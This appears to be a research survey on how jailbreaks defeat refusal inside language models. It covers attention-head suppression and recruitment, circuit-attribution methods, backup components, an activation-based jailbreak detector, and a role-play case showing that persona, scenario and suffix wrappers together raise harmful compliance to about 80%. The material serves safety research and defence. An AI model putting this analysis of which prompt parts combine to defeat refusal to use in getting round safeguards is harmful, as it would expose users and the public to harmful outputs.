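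To test whether the compromised heads matter, the researchers pushed their outputs against refusal on plain harmful requests. Both models then complied with most of the requests, while the same push on random heads had a much smaller effect. Suppressing these heads is enough to make refusal fail, but the researchers acknowledge that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways. The push could also have turned some heads' contribution to refusal negative, so that they actively opposed it, which would imitate recruitment as well as suppression.

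The researchers used the same linearity to divide each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. The tokens of the harmful request had little effect on the difference between the groups, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The attack's own wording lowered the compromised heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the safety-aligned heads' scores by about the same amount.

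The researchers take the safety-aligned heads as evidence that the model still represents harm during a successful attack. But if the attack's wording makes these heads more active, they may be responding to text that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not the request is harmful. Testing a benign request with the same attack wording would help distinguish these explanations.

Attacks reduced refusal-related activity in the middle and later layers to about 56% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Removing the contribution of the safety-aligned heads lowered the remaining activity by another 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so these heads account for only part of it.

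### Detecting a jailbreak from the surviving signal

A signal that survives an attack can be used to detect that attack. The researchers built a detector that reads the model's activity before the model starts to answer. It chooses components whose scores on harmful and benign prompts overlap by less than 0.3, expresses each score in standard deviations from that component's average on benign prompts, and takes the mean of the highest ones. If that mean exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt. The method doesn't require training the model, but it needs labelled prompts to choose the components and settings.

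The detector's F1 score on Llama-3-8B averaged 0.888 across ten test collections. F1 balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms, and 1 is the best possible score. Counting the model's own refusals as detections gave 0.797, and WildGuard, a classifier trained for this purpose, scored 0.880. The gain over the model's own refusals was much larger on Qwen-7B, from 0.506 to 0.860. On Llama-2-7B the average rose from 0.664 to 0.752, but the model's own refusals scored slightly higher on two of the three collections of adversarial prompts.

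These results are good evidence that a model that fails to refuse often still contains information about harm. They are weaker evidence about the particular heads in the classification, because on Llama-3-8B the detector averages 875 of 1,055 candidate components, including many that are neither compromised nor safety-aligned. A developer could still use the detector as a safeguard without knowing which components failed.

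The classification can miss recruitment because its first step discards any head that responds similarly to plain harmful and benign requests. A head that responds weakly to both and opposes refusal only inside a jailbreak would never reach the second step.

### By stage

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) divides the path from request to reply into detection, routing and output. During detection, the model forms a representation of the sensitive content. During routing, a "gate" head reads that representation and writes a small signal, which "amplifier" heads in later layers strengthen. The output may be a refusal, an evasion, a slanted answer or a factual one.

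The main case is Qwen3-8B, tested on 120 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, each paired with a similar question about somewhere else. The model refused only about 8% of the sensitive questions, so this case is as much about steering and evasion as about refusal. Frank also tested Phi-4-mini on harmful requests.

Frank used three kinds of measurement to find the gate, and they ranked the heads differently. The gate ranked below 150th of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the gap between answering and refusing. It ranked sixth when Frank removed the politically sensitive direction from one head's output at a time. It ranked first only when Frank swapped outputs between the sensitive question and its control, a test limited to ten heads. Replacing the gate's output on the sensitive question with its output on the control weakened the routing signal by 1.1%,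 and the reverse swap strengthened it by 0.3%. Randomly relabelling the prompts produced a combined effect this large less than once in a thousand tries. The effect is reliable, but a 1.1% change is much less control than the name "gate" suggests.

Removing the gate and measuring the heads after it gives better evidence for an ordered sequence. In Qwen3-8B, five of six amplifiers weakened, by 5% to 26%. In Phi-4-mini, the amplifiers weakened by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% when Frank removed random heads at similar depths. The gate influences the amplifiers, but they also get much of their input from elsewhere. Together, the gate and amplifiers supply less than 1% of the final signal in Qwen3-8B. Most of the rest comes from other attention heads, and about 23% comes from MLP layers.

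Frank reports the pattern in nine models from six developers, but traced the gate's effect on amplifiers in only three. In the other six, the evidence is a head that stands out in the swapping test. For Mistral-7B, that head is in the last layer, so there are no later heads to amplify its signal. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120, so a small set of prompts can suggest the wrong head. Single heads also mattered less in larger models. The largest effect of removing one head was 17 times smaller in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 than in Phi-4-mini.

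Dividing a circuit by stage helps with repair because a failure at one stage can pass to the next. In another test, encoding requests to disguise them weakened detection, and the gate's direct contribution in Phi-4-mini fell by 78%. When Frank replaced the gate's output with its output on the undisguised request, Phi-4-mini refused again in six of eight cases. This suggests that the routing stage still worked but lacked its usual input because detection had failed. The same repair never restored refusal in Qwen3-8B, perhaps because that model spreads the job over more heads.

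We can't tell from a component's stage whether it supports or opposes refusal. An anti-refusal head could weaken detection, interfere with routing or promote an agreeable first word. Frank may have found an example of interference. One of the amplifier heads in Qwen3-8B grew about 10% stronger when the gate was removed, and Frank describes it as working against the routing signal.

### By example

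The groupings so far divide a circuit found by averaging over many prompts. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) questions this averaging because a model may use different mechanisms on different examples of the same behaviour, and an averaged circuit would merge them.

They tested this by mixing two unrelated tasks in equal parts, and measured how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves:

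faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything removed) ÷ (full model − everything removed)

Each term is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, so a faithful circuit scores close to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, one mixture combined addition with a task that asks which object is in which box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
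|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both because it is mostly the two circuits joined together. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. Its high faithfulness did not reveal this structure.

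A model can also use separate mechanisms within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the syntax, complexity or subject of four tasks, then tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another variant of the same task. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because success in one direction could mean that one circuit contains the other.

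Their alternative groups the examples before looking for circuits:

1. Use attribution patching, or a similar method, to score every edge on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that makes up 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per example and put similar examples in the same cluster.
4. Find a circuit for each cluster with any ordinary method.
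5. Test every circuit on held-out examples from the whole dataset.

Clustering separated unrelated tasks perfectly but was less reliable at separating variants of the same task. For four of the seven pairs of variants with the clearest differences, it produced circuits that each explained mainly one variant, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Splitting the examples at random revealed a boundary in two of the seven pairs. For variants that shared more of their mechanism, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random split. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

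None of their tasks involved refusal, but the same problem applies to jailbreaks. A circuit found from a pool of attacks could combine heads that one attack suppresses with heads that another recruits, and still reproduce the jailbroken behaviour very well. Clustering by edge scores could separate those attacks without relying on their names, which may not match how they work inside the model.

The method would need some changes for this purpose. Step 2 discards the signs of the edge scores, which are needed to search for recruitment. Clusters might form around length or format, because jailbreaks vary widely in both. The sample could also be too small. Rai and colleagues used 1,000 examples for each mixture, but the study of compromised heads had only 176 successful pairs for Llama-3-8B, and dividing those among several clusters would leave very few in each.

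### Recruitment against suppression

More studies report suppression than recruitment, but several of them had little chance of finding recruitment. The table shows what each found and whether it looked for both:

| Study | Attack | Components that support refusal | Components that oppose refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Odd-character suffix | Weaker | Not included in the search |
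| Yeo and colleagues | Rewording and framing words | Weaker | Not included in the search |
| *Robust Harmful Features* | Several, pooled | Some weaker, some stronger | Removed by the first filter if quiet on plain requests |
| He and colleagues | Seven, separately | Clearly weaker in 27 of 35 combinations | Stronger in all 35 |
| Agarwal | Role-play wrapper | Stronger | Stronger by a larger amount |
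| *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* | Agreeable opening in the reply | Present, change not measured separately | Present, increase likely but not measured directly |

The studies that looked for both kinds of component found at least some increase in opposition to refusal. The larger number of suppression results therefore shouldn't count as evidence against recruitment, though this finding doesn't show that recruitment is the more common cause of jailbreaks.

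Some of the disagreement comes from which attack was used. PAIR left the refusing head above 90% of its normal level in four of He and colleagues' five models. This agrees with Chua and colleagues' finding that successful PAIR prompts still activate the refusal direction. DeepInception almost silenced that head in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In those two models, a study of PAIR alone would therefore find much less suppression than a study of DeepInception.

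The effect of a jailbreak also differs between models. GPTFuzz cut the refusing head to 28% of its normal level in Llama-2-7B but left it unchanged in Vicuna-7B, although He and colleagues found the important heads in the same positions in both. Vicuna is a Llama model with further training, so training alone may change how the same heads respond. The comparison isn't exact, because on harmless requests Vicuna's refusing head is still at 43% of its normal level while Llama's is close to zero, so Vicuna's has less room to fall.

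Results for PAIR conflict, perhaps because the studies used different measures. Swain and Dutta found that PAIR usually weakened the safety-related features they tracked, while Chua and colleagues and He and colleagues found that it left the refusal output largely intact. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring of Swain and Dutta's features tended to write away from the refusal direction, so a jailbreak could suppress them without directly lowering the refusal signal.

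Depth matters for a similar reason. *Robust Harmful Features* and He and colleagues both studied Llama-2-7B and included GCG among their attacks. The compromised heads are mostly in the first four layers, whereas the refusing head that GCG left untouched is in layer 21, beyond the layers that the study of compromised heads covered. Both results could be right if the later head gets its signal by routes that bypass the compromised heads. The study of compromised heads also pooled its attacks, so GCG may have contributed little to the suppression it found.

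Recruitment can look like suppression, depending on where the scale's zero point is set. *Robust Harmful Features* would call a head compromised even if its score fell past zero and the head began to oppose refusal. The working definition used here counts part of that change as recruitment. The published scores are relative to each head's benign average, so they don't show how many of the compromised heads began to oppose refusal.

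The causal evidence is uneven as well. Suppressing early heads can be enough to make refusal fail, although that experiment may have suppressed them more than real attacks do. For recruitment, removing continuation heads reduces attack success, but only for one type of attack and by less than a third. Activity in the affirmative heads rises under every attack that He and colleagues tested, but these heads are in later layers, so they could be helping to cause compliance or merely carrying out a decision made earlier. Applying the repair test for recruitment described at the start to these heads would help distinguish the two possibilities.

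## Attributing an effect to components that interact

Removing three continuation heads from Llama-2 left at least 70% of the attack's successes in place. The heads may play only a small part in the jailbreak, or other components may take over when the heads are removed, even if the heads normally do all of the work. Testing components one at a time can't distinguish these explanations, because the components' separate effects don't have to add up to the effect of changing them together.

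### The interaction between two components

Let A and B be two components that a jailbreak recruits. Call a component active when it keeps its jailbroken output, and inactive when an experimenter returns it to its output on the plain request. Let f be the rate of harmful compliance, from 0 to 1, with only the named components active. The interaction is:

interaction = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

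It is zero when A has the same effect whether or not B is active. Here are two invented jailbreaks at the extremes:

| Active components | Either suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a jailbreak works through two components, A and B. If either is enough to produce compliance, removing only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. A developer would have to counter both to repair the model. If the jailbreak needs both components, removing either one stops it completely, so the two effects add up to twice the jailbreak's success rate. A developer could then repair the model by countering just one.

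Some studies define interaction as the effect of removing both components minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This reverses the sign, so the interaction is +1 when either component suffices and −1 when both are needed.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, removed attention heads and MLP neurons separately and together. In its clearest case, the separate effects added up to about 7.6 and the joint effect was about 5.8. The paper calls this overlap redundancy, which can be confusing because components that could replace each other would show the opposite pattern, with small separate effects and a large joint one.

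*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), has a similar problem. It concludes that six heads compensate for each other because removing them together caused only 0.17 to 0.24 times as much disruption as the sum of their separate effects. However, if all six were needed, removing any one would cause the full disruption, and the ratio would be one sixth, or about 0.17. The heads therefore seem more likely to depend on each other than to be able to replace each other.

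The interaction also depends on how the effect is measured. In the earlier example of patching in both directions, the two heads' effects added up, so their interaction on the refusal score is zero. If compliance is measured instead, the interaction is +1 if the model refuses when the score is above 1 point, and −1 if it refuses only above 4. Limits on the scale can also create an interaction, which is one possible reason why, in the role-play case below, an MLP layer and a group of heads had a joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. It is therefore worth calculating the interaction on a graded score as well as on the model's replies.

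### Why a credit score can't show the mechanism

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common way to divide credit among components that interact. The calculation starts with no components active and adds them one at a time, recording how much f changes when each one joins. It then averages these changes over every possible order:

credit for k = (1/m!) × Σ [f(components before k, and k) − f(components before k)]

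Here m is the number of components, and the sum is over all m! possible orders. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applies this formula to attention heads, but its f is the output of a classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. A head's score therefore measures its contribution to the classifier's output, which may differ from its effect on the answer.

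Two components can be added in only two orders. If either component suffices, A changes f by 1 when it joins first and by 0 when it joins second, so its average is one half. If both are needed, these changes are reversed and the average is still one half. B gets the same score as A in each case. The scores add up to the whole effect, which is one reason researchers like Shapley values, but they are the same for both jailbreaks, even though the two need different repairs.

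The same calculation can be written using the interaction:

credit for A = f(A) − f(none) + ½ × interaction

This gives 1 − ½ in the first case and 0 + ½ in the second, so both score ½. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) chooses which heads to prune from a model using a version for many heads, which adds half of each pair's interaction and ignores interactions among larger groups. A study should report the solo effect and the interaction separately, because a single number that combines them doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

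The average interaction between two components can miss an interaction that depends on a third. Suppose a model complies when at least two of A, B and C are active. When C is inactive, A and B are both needed, so their interaction is +1. When C is active, either A or B is enough, so their interaction is −1. The average is zero, the same as for components that don't interact.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove a related result for a system whose output depends on whether an odd number of its three inputs are on. Some interaction scores are zero for every pair of inputs. Others are a quarter, positive or negative, for each pair, although the effect belongs to all three inputs together. Aghilar and colleagues instead report each pair's strongest positive and strongest negative interactions across all settings of the other components.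 In the two-out-of-three example, both would have a size of 1. When they tested this approach on every combination of ten attention heads in GPT-2, it separated backup heads from pairs that work together.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use logic gates to describe how several inputs affect the component that receives them. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate adds them up. They built a toy network in which two heads each output 1, then applied a different function to the sum, s, for each gate:

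AND: max(0, s − 1)

OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − s)

When both heads are active, the sum of their outputs, s, is 2, and the AND and OR functions both give 1. When only one is active, s is 1, so AND gives 0 and OR still gives 1. The ADDER gate uses the sum itself, with the second head's output changed to 1.5.

Changing one input at a time in a clean run (here, the jailbreak) or a corrupted one (the plain request) gives these results:

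| Gate | Corrupting one input in the clean run | Restoring one input in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The effect disappears | No change |
| OR | No change | The effect returns |
| ADDER | The effect weakens | Part of the effect returns |

Corrupting a clean run therefore finds AND and ADDER inputs, and restoring a corrupted run finds OR and ADDER inputs. Chen and colleagues run both experiments and compare the resulting circuits. They label an edge AND if only corruption finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the corruption circuit were much larger, it would include ADDER edges that the restoration circuit had left out, and those edges would be mislabeled as AND.

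Most circuit searches only corrupt clean runs, and they miss inputs to OR gates to different degrees. ACDC tests edges one at a time, so it discards the first input to an OR gate because the second is still active, then keeps the second because the first is gone. Training a mask also tends to keep only one input, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. Edge attribution patching can miss both, because it estimates each edge's effect with all the others still active. This may be one reason it did worse than subnetwork probing in Mehrbod and colleagues' study of a jailbreak circuit.

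Chen and colleagues tested their approach on GPT-2 small with three language tasks, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. They compared circuits with the same number of edges, from 100 to 5,000. Removing a circuit found with both experiments damaged the model's performance more than removing one found by corruption alone, so the combined circuits probably contained more of the interchangeable parts. The combined circuits also varied less between searches with different random seeds. They reproduced the model's behaviour no better, as the theory predicts, because one input to an OR gate is enough to reproduce its effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the advantage of their circuits hard to demonstrate.

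The labels were checked by removing either one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing the second edge added little damage. For OR gates, removing the first edge had little effect, but this partly follows from the labeling method, since an edge gets the OR label only if the corruption search didn't find it. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

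Chen and colleagues then compared the gates with the known roles of GPT-2's heads in the name task. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. For example, the heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect a duplicate word and from heads that attend to the previous token. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function. The study didn't test jailbreaks or refusals, but if jailbreak circuits follow the same pattern, several heads that promote an agreeable opening might be interchangeable, while a head that responds to a persona and one that responds to a format might both be needed.

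### Backup components and self-repair

A backup component does little until another component is removed. *Interpretability in the Wild* first described backup heads, in a GPT-2 circuit where three heads copy the correct name to the end of a sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing these three heads lowered the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss, and their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

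*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole layers. Knocking out one attention layer during factual recall caused another to increase its effect. This surprised the researchers because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to compensate seems to waste parameters.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing the fall in the output with the direct contribution that the model lost:

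self-repair = change in output − change in the removed component's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the output falls by more than 0.5, self-repair is negative, because later components also work less well after the removal. The paper's term for this is downstream breakage.

The idea that backups lie dormant may be wrong in many cases. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are usually counterweights, which oppose the main component even when nobody has removed anything. When the main signal weakens, so does the opposition, and this looks like repair. They describe a component's contribution with a straight line:

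contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main component's signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (fully reversed). "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on that signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

Ahmad and colleagues varied λ in four chat models that were judging whether statements were true. In 68 of the 81 cases they tested, the contribution changed steadily with λ, and 52 of these were counterweights. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after the signal was lost would have stayed flat and then risen. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ also predicted those at two other values well. The proportion of counterweights may not generalize, because they selected neurons and directions that write words related to truth or falsehood.

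A component that opposes refusal more strongly as the main refusal signal grows would complicate a repair. Suppose the component subtracts 0.3 points from refusal for every point of the main signal. If a jailbreak lowers that signal from 6 to 2, the component's opposition falls from 1.8 to 0.6, so the jailbreak isn't working by activating this anti-refusal component. When a developer restores the 4 points of main signal, the component's opposition rises by 1.2 points, and refusal increases by only 2.8.

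### Finding backups without testing every combination

The direct way to find backups is to test every combination of components, but n components have 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten heads and more than a million for 20. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. An experimenter would also have to repeat each test on many prompts.

Gong and colleagues reduce this cost by starting with a known set of important components, S. For every other component u, they compare the effect of removing it before and after they remove S:

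growth = (effect of removing u without S) − (effect of removing u with S present)

If either of two components is enough on its own, removing u has no effect while S is present and an effect of 1 once S is removed, so u's effect grows by 1. With two components, this growth is the interaction with its sign reversed. When S has more members, the growth combines all of u's interactions with them, without testing each one separately. The method takes two runs for each candidate, plus two shared by all candidates. With three known heads in Llama-2-7B, that is 2,044 runs per prompt.

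In the GPT-2 name circuit, the method had a 94% chance of ranking a documented backup head above another head, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The first method's chance fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that caused similar damage, so finding the backups depended on removing the right heads.

They also tested whether the highest-ranked heads were compensating. After removing the main heads, they froze the top eight at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The gap between the names fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze randomly chosen heads. The method was less accurate beyond this circuit. Across 12 tests covering several mechanisms, the rank correlation between growth and separately measured repair averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in 11 of them.

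Gong and colleagues didn't apply this method to jailbreaks, but a researcher could return the known continuation heads to their plain level and then look for other heads that start to matter. If this revealed backup heads, they would help explain why the attack still mostly worked after the continuation heads were removed.

### Dormant features that support refusal

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (AAAI 2026), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues looked for backups among the features that support refusal. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests. They began with features close to the refusal direction and kept those with a large effect on the probability that the reply would begin with "I".

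Many of the features Prakash and colleagues kept were inactive on the prompts where they seemed necessary, including 77 of 110 in Llama. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing by itself, but interventions on refusal were much less effective when these features were left out. They infer that suppressing the active features activates the inactive ones, which then partly replace them. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

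Suppressing only the active features made 74% of the dormant ones in Llama become active on tokens from the chat template, nearly all of them on the token that marks the start of the text. This is a strange place for a backup that recognises harm. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so activity at the first token can't depend on what the user asked. The intervention itself probably caused this activity, although it could still influence later tokens and affect refusal. In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens.

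Prakash and colleagues also raised the activity of these features on harmless requests. Gemma described meditation as harmful and refused to discuss it at higher settings. Llama did not clearly refuse. The evidence that these features can support refusal is therefore stronger for Gemma.

To find more features that interact, they used a factorisation machine, a type of model that developers often use in recommendation systems. It predicts an outcome from each feature's activation, xᵢ, and from the products of pairs of activations:

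prediction = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

The first sum covers single features and the second covers pairs. Each feature has a weight, wᵢ, and a list of 20 numbers, vᵢ. The dot product of two features' lists is the strength of their interaction. With 1,000 features, the lists require 20,000 numbers, while a separate weight for every pair would require 499,500.

Prakash and colleagues trained the machine on activations from harmful and benign prompts, then selected features whose lists resembled those of the features they had already found. In Llama, intervening on these features affected refusal on more than three times as many prompts as intervening on features chosen with a linear probe, which gives each feature a weight but ignores pairs of features. They conclude that the features interact non-linearly.

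The comparison favours the factorisation machine, because its search started from features that were known to matter, while the probe ranked features only by their weights. The machine also can't learn how a feature interacts with others if that feature is dormant on all of its training prompts, because any product that includes the feature is zero. The machine may be good at finding related features, but confirming that one is a backup still requires removing the components it would replace.

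These experiments test refusal of plain requests, and Prakash and colleagues leave jailbreak prompts to future work. If refusal has backup components, a jailbreak that suppresses the main refusal components must also stop the backups from restoring refusal.

### Harm and refusal features inside attention

Attention can make two features depend on each other because it multiplies them. The token that is gathering information supplies a query, and each token it can draw from supplies a key. The attention score between them is a sum over pairs of features:

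score = Σ qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ

Here q and k are the activations of the query-side and key-side features, and w is the strength of their interaction in that head. If q is 2, k is 3 and w is −1, the pair lowers the score by 6. Removing either feature removes the whole effect, as in an AND gate.

In an informal note from November 2025, Anthropic describes harm and refusal features that interact this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, which is about chance.

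The model still seemed to represent the right answers, since a feature for correct answers was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. Normally, certain attention heads match that feature with another that represents the need to answer a multiple-choice question, and so pass the right letter forward. After the harmful statement, a feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative appeared on the query side. It interacted negatively with harm features on the key side, which disrupted the heads' attention to the right answer. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer feature.

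The researchers tested this by steering the model against the refusal feature, which raised accuracy to 93%. Steering only the query side of some heads in the middle layers had the same result, which is good evidence that the effect runs through attention. However, weakening the harm feature on the correct answer didn't consistently restore accuracy. If the effect were a simple product of the two features, weakening either one should work. The researchers suggest that several features may represent harm, so weakening one leaves the others. The harm features could then be interchangeable, though the mechanism needs at least one of them together with the refusal feature.

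Anthropic asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, and the note concerns a model that withholds answers, not a jailbreak. But if ordinary refusals use similar pairs, a jailbreak could weaken refusal by changing either member of a pair. An attribution graph with frozen attention wouldn't show this.

### Effects that pass through later components

A component's total effect on refusal includes what it writes toward or against refusal (its direct effect) and the changes it causes in later components (its indirect effect). Here is an invented jailbreak that recruits an early head, which then suppresses a later refusal head:

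| Run | Early head | Refusal head | Everything else | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Jailbreak | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Jailbreak, early head restored | 0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Jailbreak, refusal head restored | −1 | 6 | −1 | 4 |
| Jailbreak, early head restored and refusal head frozen | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

By direct contribution, the effect is mostly suppression, because the refusal head accounts for 4 of the 5 points lost. But restoring the recruited early head recovers all 5 points, so that head caused the suppression. A study of late layers could therefore correctly report suppression, while one of early layers could correctly report recruitment.

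The separate effects also add up to more than the jailbreak's total effect. Restoring the early head recovers 5 points and restoring the refusal head recovers 4, but the jailbreak removed only 5. Both effects include the same 4 points, because the change in the early head caused the loss in the refusal head.

A search based on direct contributions could easily overlook the early head. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, for example, uses a probe to trace each head's contribution in reasoning models. It finds a small share of heads that work against refusal. Removing them raises the refusal score, which confirms that they matter, but the probe could rank a head low if it acts mainly through other heads.

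Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that interactions affect activation patching even when a researcher tests only one component. Let A be that component, and let B be everything that carries the effect of the prompt around it. The two directions of patching then measure different things:

effect of removing A from the jailbreak = f(AB) − f(B)

effect of adding A to the plain request = f(A) − f(none)

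Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction formula. The two directions agree only when A doesn't interact with the rest of the model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each measure. When the two prompts differed by a single word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the names in the name task with unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The interaction can be larger when the prompts' activations differ more and when later layers respond less evenly. A jailbreak usually differs from the plain request by much more than a few names, so patching in only one direction may be especially misleading.

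Neither removing components nor adding them to the other run ranks them correctly. Removal underrates backup heads, because their interaction with the rest of the model is negative. Adding a component to the other run underrates heads that work only when certain others are active. Measurements of large groups can also mislead. Removing all 144 heads from GPT-2 small lowered its score on the name task by less than removing only the 26 heads in the known circuit, presumably because some of the other heads had been lowering the score.

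### Freezing tests and null results

Freezing a later component can show whether an earlier one acts through it. In the example above, restoring the early head raises the refusal score by 5 points. Freezing the refusal head at its jailbroken output during the same test reduces the increase to 1 point, so the early head must produce the other 4 through the refusal head. This method resembles path patching, but it blocks one route and leaves the others open.

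Chowdhury and colleagues ran this kind of test on a role-play jailbreak of Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the output of one MLP layer reduced harmful compliance. They then repeated the replacement while restoring a group of later heads to their original outputs, and the reduction was unchanged. They conclude that the MLP layer and the heads both influence the response, but that the results don't establish a pathway from the layer to the heads.

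The null result is evidence against a strong route from the MLP layer through those heads. It doesn't show that the MLP layer acts directly on the output, because its effect could pass through other components. Some of those might also compensate when the heads can't respond, hiding a route the model normally uses. The test covered only 32 requests, so one changed reply would shift the result by about 3 percentage points, and the test could miss a weak connection.

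A positive result also needs a control, because freezing any large part of a model can weaken an earlier component's effect. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compared their results with those from restoring random groups of heads or nearby layers. When they tested later layers in the same way, the results were no different from the controls. To judge how informative these null results are, a researcher could run the same test, with the same number of requests, on a connection that path patching has already confirmed. If the test missed that connection too, the null results would be weak evidence against the other connections.

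## A worked case of roleplay jailbreaks

Chowdhury and colleagues study role-play jailbreaks using most of the methods described so far. They first find which parts of a prompt matter, then where in the model the response to harm weakens, and finally which heads and layers are responsible.

### The design

The study covers the models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The harmful requests come from the standard collections AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400), and each has a handwritten benign counterpart. The researchers also wrote four wrappers, which present a request as part of an academic analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study.

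Every wrapper has three parts. The persona gives the model a role, the scenario introduces the request as part of a situation, and the suffix adds a task, rules and output instructions after the request. Including or omitting each part gives eight versions of every prompt, one of which is the plain request. GPT-5.1 judged each response and labelled it as refusal, harmful compliance or other.

The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and collection. Averaged over the four complete wrappers, they refused at most 10.4%.

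### How the parts of the prompt combine

The researchers ran all eight versions on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. These are the averages for the three models other than Qwen3:

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
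| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part of the prompt raises harmful compliance much on its own. Added to the plain request, the scenario raises it by 5.4 points and the suffix by 12.5, but the two together raise it by 51.9, which is 34.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects (an interaction of +34.0). When the persona is already present, the scenario adds 32.8 points, the suffix adds 33.2 and both add 62.5, an interaction of −3.5. With Qwen3 included, Chowdhury and colleagues report interactions of +35.0 without the persona and −9.2 with it.

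Without a persona, the scenario and the suffix mostly raise harmful compliance only when used together, but adding a persona lets either one produce much of the increase alone. Part of the negative interaction could arise because harmful compliance can't exceed 100%, which leaves the last part added less room to raise it.

Uncertain labels also make the interaction estimates less reliable. The judge was uncertain about 9,302 of 58,496 responses, 8,001 of which were counted as harmful compliance. Even if every uncertain label were wrong in the way that most weakened the results, adding the scenario to the suffix would still raise harmful compliance, and so would adding the suffix to the scenario. But either interaction could have the opposite sign. That worst case is very unlikely, though much less labeling error could eliminate the small negative interaction.

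The refusal rate alone would have been a poor measure here. The models refused about equally often with persona and scenario (23.6%) as with scenario and suffix (23.7%), but harmful compliance differed by 15 points.

### Where the response to harm weakens

To follow the harm signal through the model, the researchers compare each harmful request with its benign counterpart. Let r be the average difference between their internal states when both are plain, and δ the same difference when both are inside a wrapper. The share of the plain difference that survives is:

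score = (δ · r) ÷ (r · r)

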